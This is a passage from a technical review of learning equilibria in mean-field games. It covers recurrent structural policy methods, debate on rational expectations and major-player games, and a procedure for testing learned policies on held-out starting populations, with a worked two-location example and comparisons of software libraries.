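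This assumes that an agent's private past adds no information about the economy. Wibault and colleagues give a counterexample with two states, each holding half the population. A common shock, fixed at the start, makes everyone either stay in their state or switch. The mean field is the same in both cases and the public signal contains no information about the shock, but an agent who remembers her previous state can identify it. If the reward is 1 for naming the shock correctly, she always earns it, whereas an agent using the recurrent policy earns it half the time.

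They tested the method in three games:

- The linear-quadratic game is similar to Wu and colleagues' version with common noise, but agents see only the population's mean position.
- In a beach bar game with 100 positions, the bar may close halfway through, and agents beside it at closing time incur a large penalty. They see the mean position, the bar's location and whether it is open, but not the time.
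- The macroeconomic game follows Krusell and Smith, with 200 wealth levels, five income levels and 128 periods. Agents see the interest rate and the wage.

The comparison included the memoryless structural method, Master Online Mirror Descent and two versions of proximal policy optimisation (a standard reinforcement learning algorithm), one with memory and one without. Each method ran with ten random seeds. The recurrent structural method reached the lowest or second-lowest exploitability in every game. In training time on the same type of processor, both structural methods converged about ten times faster than the reinforcement learning methods, partly because they avoid single-agent simulations between population updates.

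The memoryless methods did poorly in the first two games. At the beach bar, only agents with memory learned to move away just before the possible closing time, because they could tell from the history of signals how long the game had lasted.

In the macroeconomic game, the two structural methods had similar exploitability, although only the one with memory learned to spend its wealth as the end approached. Discounting probably explains why this difference had so little effect on exploitability. With a discount factor of 0.95, a reward in the last period counts for about 0.14% of one at the start. Wibault and colleagues regard the behaviour with memory as more realistic. But if the model is meant to represent households with an infinite horizon, this spending is a side effect of ending the game after finitely many periods.

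Master Online Mirror Descent did worse than the structural methods in the macroeconomic game, even though prices reveal most of what agents need to know. Wibault and colleagues suggest that the number of states and actions is the reason. Agents choose one of 20 levels for the proportion of available resources they consume. A Q-network learns a separate value for each level and has difficulty using the fact that 50% lies between 45% and 55%. The structural methods learn a smooth distribution over proportions. When the researchers replaced this distribution with 20 unrelated probabilities, exploitability rose, which supports their explanation. Poor tuning is a less likely cause, since they tried 243 configurations of mirror descent and only three of each structural method.

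The mirror descent policies in this test use public signals as inputs, not the mean field. The result is therefore evidence about learning action values in a large game, and it doesn't rule out that a policy would do better if it depended on the wealth distribution.

### Should households forecast a distribution?

Moll argues that economists should stop trying to solve the master equation for such models. Households care about wages and interest rates, but current prices are not enough to predict future ones. A household with rational expectations therefore has to forecast the whole wealth distribution, which requires knowing how all the other households save. Someone deciding on a mortgage would have to predict interest rates from the asset holdings of everyone in the economy. Moll concludes that it is implausible that households perform a calculation that researchers with powerful computers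 struggle with.

The same objection applies to the Krusell-Smith shortcut, since few people forecast interest rates from average wealth. Moll prefers methods in which people forecast prices directly, and sets three conditions. The methods should make the model easier to solve, agree with survey and other evidence on what people expect, and let expectations change when policy changes. Structural Policy Gradient meets the first and third conditions, but Yang and colleagues do not present it as a realistic account of how people learn.

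The main arguments for rational expectations predate Moll's essay, which quotes several of them. Robert Lucas and Edward Prescott argued in 1971 that if forecasts differ systematically from actual prices, the errors are costly and people can easily correct them. Thomas Sargent argues that rational expectations remove a free choice from the model. Forecasts can be wrong in endless ways, so a researcher who abandons the assumption could pick whichever error produces the desired result.

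Moll accepts both concerns, so his alternative requires expectations to stay close to actual prices in familiar conditions. The remaining disagreement is partly about how much a household would gain by knowing the distribution. If it would gain almost nothing, the argument from costly errors is weak against a policy based on prices. Wibault and colleagues measured something close to this gain. Their exploitability measure compares each policy with a deviator who sees everything, so it includes the loss from limited information as well as any failure to reach equilibrium.

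Some researchers keep rational expectations but reduce the computation. Bourany (2025) describes the distribution by a finite set of moments, as Krusell and Smith did, and proposes a way to keep households' forecasts consistent with how the economy evolves.

Moll's objection concerns models of real people, so it isn't a reason to avoid computing a master policy for other purposes, such as measuring how much worse a simpler policy performs.

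### When one player can move the population

Some changes that affect the whole population come from a decision instead of chance. In the third model of Yang and colleagues, the central bank sets interest rates by a fixed formula, so households can treat unexpected changes in the rate as common noise. If the bank chose rates to pursue its own goal, it would become a major player, one whose actions affect the whole population.

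Cui and colleagues (2024) study games with one major player and many small players in *Learning Discrete-Time Major-Minor Mean Field Games*. All players use policies that depend on the mean field and the major player's state. The major player's random transitions and choices make the mean field random, so these games include ordinary common noise as a special case.

The equilibrium test is different for a major player because its deviations change the mean field, whereas a single household's do not. If a central bank deviates, households face different interest rates and the wealth distribution evolves differently. Measuring how much the bank could gain by deviating therefore requires simulating the population again for each alternative policy. Cui and colleagues compute equilibria with a form of fictitious play that divides the simplex into cells, which limits it to games with few individual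 states. Wibault and colleagues suggest extending hybrid methods to games with a major player by treating that player's behaviour as part of the common noise.

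## Testing a learned policy on new populations

A low training loss doesn't show that a network's action probabilities are close to equilibrium, especially for mean fields unlike its training data. Perrin and colleagues introduced the basic test, which compares several policies on both the starting populations used in training and others held out. Wu and colleagues later adopted it, and the procedure below builds on it.

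### The test procedure

1. Choose the training starts, and hold out others of several kinds: some between the training starts, some outside their range, and some with everyone in one state. Use a further set for tuning, or the held-out scores will look too good.
2. Freeze the policy, run it forward from each start and store the resulting flow. If the transition probabilities are known, compute the flow exactly. Otherwise, simulate a large number of agents.
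3. Work backward along the stored flow with the Bellman equation to get V₀(x), the most that a deviator who starts in state x can earn. Repeat the calculation with the policy's own action probabilities in place of the maximum to get V₀^π(x). The exploitability is Σₓ μ₀(x) [V₀(x) − V₀^π(x)].
4. Report the mean and the worst exploitability over the held-out starts, both in the game's own units and as a fraction of the equilibrium reward.
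5. Solve the game separately for each start, and measure the distance between the equilibrium flow and the learned one. Perrin and colleagues average the Wasserstein distance over all time steps.

The exact best response in step 3 takes little computation, however large the policy's network is. The flow is fixed, so the deviator's table is indexed only by time, her state and her action. For an 11×11 grid with five actions and 30 steps, the table has 18,150 entries per start. A discounted game has no last step, but stopping after N steps changes each value by at most γᴺR/(1 − γ), where R is the largest absolute reward in one step.

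Perrin and colleagues point out that every distribution the population passes through in training could count as an initial distribution. A held-out initial distribution is therefore new only if it is far from every distribution in the training flows, not just from the initial ones.

The worst score in step 4 is at most the true worst, because no test covers the whole simplex. To narrow the gap, one can take the worst starting population found so far, move small groups of agents between states, and keep any change that raises exploitability.

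Disturbing the population partway through a game is another useful test. In an exploration game with 500 agents, Wu and colleagues added a second group midway. The population still spread out evenly after 200 agents joined, but not after 2,500 did. Wu and colleagues suggest that too little time remained and that the training populations had always started in one area and spread out from there. Measuring exploitability from the moment the group joined would help separate these explanations, because an equilibrium population would also run short of time.

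Dividing exploitability by the equilibrium reward makes games with different units comparable, but it fails when that reward is close to zero. In the two-location game, adding 0.5 to every agent's reward would leave exploitability unchanged but make the equilibrium reward from an even split zero. Dividing by the exploitability of a random policy from the same start avoids this problem.

### Two flawed rules in the two-location game

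In the one-round game with a moving cost of 0.2, let m again be the share of the population that starts at L. Suppose that the training starts are m = 0.1 and m = 0.9, and compare two rules:

- The linear rule reads the population and is correct at both training starts. As m rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the probability of leaving L rises in a straight line from 0 to 1/3, and the probability of leaving R falls from 1/3 to 0. Outside this range, the probabilities stay at their endpoint values.
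- The one-sixth rule ignores the population. Agents at either location switch with probability 1/6, which is the plain average of the two equilibrium policies.

From m = 0.5, the linear rule also makes a sixth of the agents at each location switch. The two groups trade places, so both locations remain half full and no agent gains by moving. A deviator who stays put saves 0.2 × 1/6, so the exploitability is about 0.033.

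Starting from m = 0.9, the one-sixth rule leaves 76.7% of the population at L. Agents who started at L get −0.767 if they stay and −0.433 if they switch. Those who started at R get −0.233 if they stay and −0.967 if they switch. The population averages −0.676, while a deviator who leaves L but stays at R averages −0.413, so the exploitability is about 0.262.

In the table, distance means the difference between the final share at L and its equilibrium value. The game is symmetric, so starting at 0.1 gives the same results as starting at 0.9.

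| Share starting at L | Equilibrium reward | Linear rule: exploitability | Linear rule: distance | One-sixth rule: exploitability | One-sixth rule: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.50 | 0.033 | 0 | 0.033 | 0 |
| 0.7 | −0.54 | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.062 | 0.033 |
| 0.9 | −0.58 | 0 | 0 | 0.262 | 0.167 |
| 1.0 | −0.60 | 0.089 | 0.067 | 0.389 | 0.233 |

The linear rule would score perfectly if tested only on the training starts, which have m = 0.1 and m = 0.9. Between those starts, its exploitability is (m − 0.1)(0.9 − m)/4.8, which peaks at about 0.033 when m = 0.5. Outside them it can be higher, reaching 0.089 when everyone starts in one place.

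Over held-out starts at 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1, the linear rule has a mean exploitability of 0.052 and a maximum of 0.089, or 15% of the equilibrium reward. The one-sixth rule has a mean of 0.187 and a maximum of 0.389, or 65%. The two rules would score the same in a test at m = 0.5 alone, because they prescribe the same actions there.

The distances add information but can't replace exploitability. From m = 0.5, both rules reproduce the equilibrium distribution exactly, even though agents are penalized for trading places. From m = 0.7, the one-sixth rule ends closer to equilibrium than the linear rule but is 2.5 times as exploitable, partly because it sends more agents from R into the crowd at L.

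Exploitability can also miss errors in a policy, because it averages over the agents' starting states. If everyone starts at L, what the policy prescribes at R does not affect its exploitability. Reporting the largest value of V₀(x) − V₀^π(x) over all states, including empty ones, would reveal such errors.

### How results can mislead

Good held-out scores are weak evidence that a policy generalizes if the test starts are too similar to the training starts. A sign of this is that a policy computed for one start also does well from the others, as happened with the random crowds of Perrin and colleagues.

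In some games, the equilibrium policy is nearly the same for every initial distribution, so a policy trained without the mean field scores as well as a population-dependent one. This happened in Wu and colleagues' linear-quadratic game. The choice of parameters can be the cause. When Wu and colleagues set the movement penalty too high in that game, every algorithm learned to keep the agents still. The same happens in the two-location game if the penalty for moving is 1 or more, because no agent can then gain by switching, whatever the initial distribution. A short horizon also limits what a test can show. Wu and colleagues considered maps larger than 25×25 uninformative for their exploration games because the agents could not explore even half of such a map before the game ended.

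An approximate best response underestimates exploitability. Some tests use a network trained to play the deviator, and others use the best of a few existing policies. If the only deviation we try against the one-sixth rule at m = 0.9 is never to move, the deviator averages −0.713. This is 0.038 worse than the population, so the estimate is −0.038. Adding "always move" raises the estimate to 0.189, still well below the true value of 0.262. The search has missed the best response if the estimate is negative or keeps rising as the deviator trains for longer.

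Giving the deviator more information than the policy has the opposite effect. In the earlier example where a coin toss puts the crowd at L or R, a deviator who sees only her own location gains nothing against the state-only equilibrium, but one who sees the whole population gains 0.045. Both figures are useful if reported along with what the deviator can see.

Wibault and colleagues use a deviator with perfect information to hold policies with and without memory to the same standard. They describe the result as an upper bound. In their formula, the maximum is inside the average over shock sequences, so the deviator can choose a different policy for each sequence, as if she knew the future shocks.

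A true equilibrium can look exploitable if the test lets a deviator know future shocks in advance. Suppose that half the population starts at each of two locations and that, after everyone has chosen where to go, a coin toss decides which location incurs an extra penalty of 0.5. Staying put is an equilibrium, but a deviator who knew the result in advance would leave the penalised location and gain 0.3, or 0.15 on average over both starting locations. Running the test on a known equilibrium reveals the problem, because its score should be zero. Averaging over the possible next shocks at each backward step, before taking the maximum, corrects the error.

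Policies with the same exploitability can behave differently. Starting from m = 0.7, the one-sixth rule and the policy solved for m = 0.9 both have an exploitability of 0.062. The first leaves 63% of the population at L, slightly above the equilibrium share of 60%, while the second leaves only 47% there. The two structural methods in Wibault and colleagues' macroeconomic game also differed in this way. Plotting the flows and action probabilities shows these differences.

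### The comparisons to ask for

A paper that claims to have learned a master policy should include at least two comparisons, one of them with the same algorithm trained without the mean-field input but otherwise unchanged. The difference in exploitability measures how much observing the population improves the policy.

The policy without the population input needs to be trained and tuned as carefully as the policy with it. The one-sixth rule would be an unfairly weak baseline, because it only averages two equilibrium policies. At m = 0.9 its exploitability is 0.262, compared with 0.045 for switching with probability 0.344, which is the state-only equilibrium when either location may be the crowded one.

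The second comparison is with a separate equilibrium solution for each start. Each solution provides the reference flow and equilibrium reward for its own start, and testing it on the other starts shows how much a policy loses when the population has a different start from the one it was solved for. The policy solved for m = 0.9 has an exploitability of 0.636 at m = 0.1, so this game needs different behaviour from different starts. The separate solutions also give a baseline for the master policy's training time. If only five starts can occur, solving the game five times may be simpler and more accurate than training a master policy.

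A random policy is also worth testing because it takes almost no work. In the two-location game, switching with probability 1/2 splits the population equally between the locations and has an exploitability of 0.1 from any starting distribution. Its worst-case exploitability is therefore much lower than the one-sixth rule's and only slightly higher than the linear rule's.

### Software for running the tests

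OpenSpiel is a general library for research on learning in games, with a module for mean-field games. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *MFGLib* that OpenSpiel's documentation describes the mean-field code as experimental and recommends it only for internal use. Their own library, also called MFGLib, is a Python package for finite-state games in discrete time.

MFGLib is suited to computing a separate solution for each starting distribution. MFGLib's *Algorithms* lists fictitious play, online mirror descent and three other methods, and each solver returns its policies, their exploitability and the running times. MFGLib's *Environments* lists ten built-in games, including a beach bar game that accepts any starting distribution. Users can also define their own games with a reward function, a transition function and one starting distribution. Testing many starting distributions requires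 a separate copy of the game for each.

MFGLib's *Quickstart* defines a policy as a set of action probabilities for each time step and state, so a policy cannot take the mean field as an input. One can still test a population-dependent policy with the library by running it forward from a starting distribution and recording the action probabilities at each step. This gives a state-only policy that MFGLib can score, with the same flow and exploitability as the original. The *Quickstart* also has a simple game for checking the setup. Agents choose left or right, crowding on the right is penalised twice as heavily, and two thirds go left at equilibrium.

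MFGLib can tune an algorithm's settings across a collection of games, such as the same game with different initial distributions. Its example uses a shifted geometric mean of exploitability, which gives little weight to one bad start. With a shift of 0.1, exploitabilities of 0, 0, 0 and 0.4 give about 0.05, compared with an ordinary mean of 0.1. Users can supply their own measure, so they can tune for the worst start instead.

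MFAX, the library that Wibault and colleagues released with their recurrent method, supports random starting distributions, common noise and partial observation. According to their comparison, OpenSpiel and MFGLib support none of these. MFAX also includes a neural-network version of online mirror descent. When a game provides exact mean-field updates, MFAX computes approximate exploitability by backward induction. For games that simulate individual agents, it reports only the agents' average return, which doesn't measure how close a policy is to equilibrium.

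Of the three test games that Wibault and colleagues describe, only the beach bar game varies the starting distribution, and only very slightly. The population always starts spread evenly over 99 of the 100 positions, with only the bar's position empty. Testing whether a policy generalises across starting distributions would require more varied ones.

Speed matters when a test covers many starting populations. Wibault and colleagues timed one mean-field update in a game with 100 states and seven actions at about 0.0003 seconds in MFAX, 0.005 in OpenSpiel and 0.36 in MFGLib. At those speeds, running a 30-step game from 1,000 starting populations, one after another, would take about nine seconds in MFAX, under three minutes in OpenSpiel and three hours in MFGLib, not counting the time to compute best responses.
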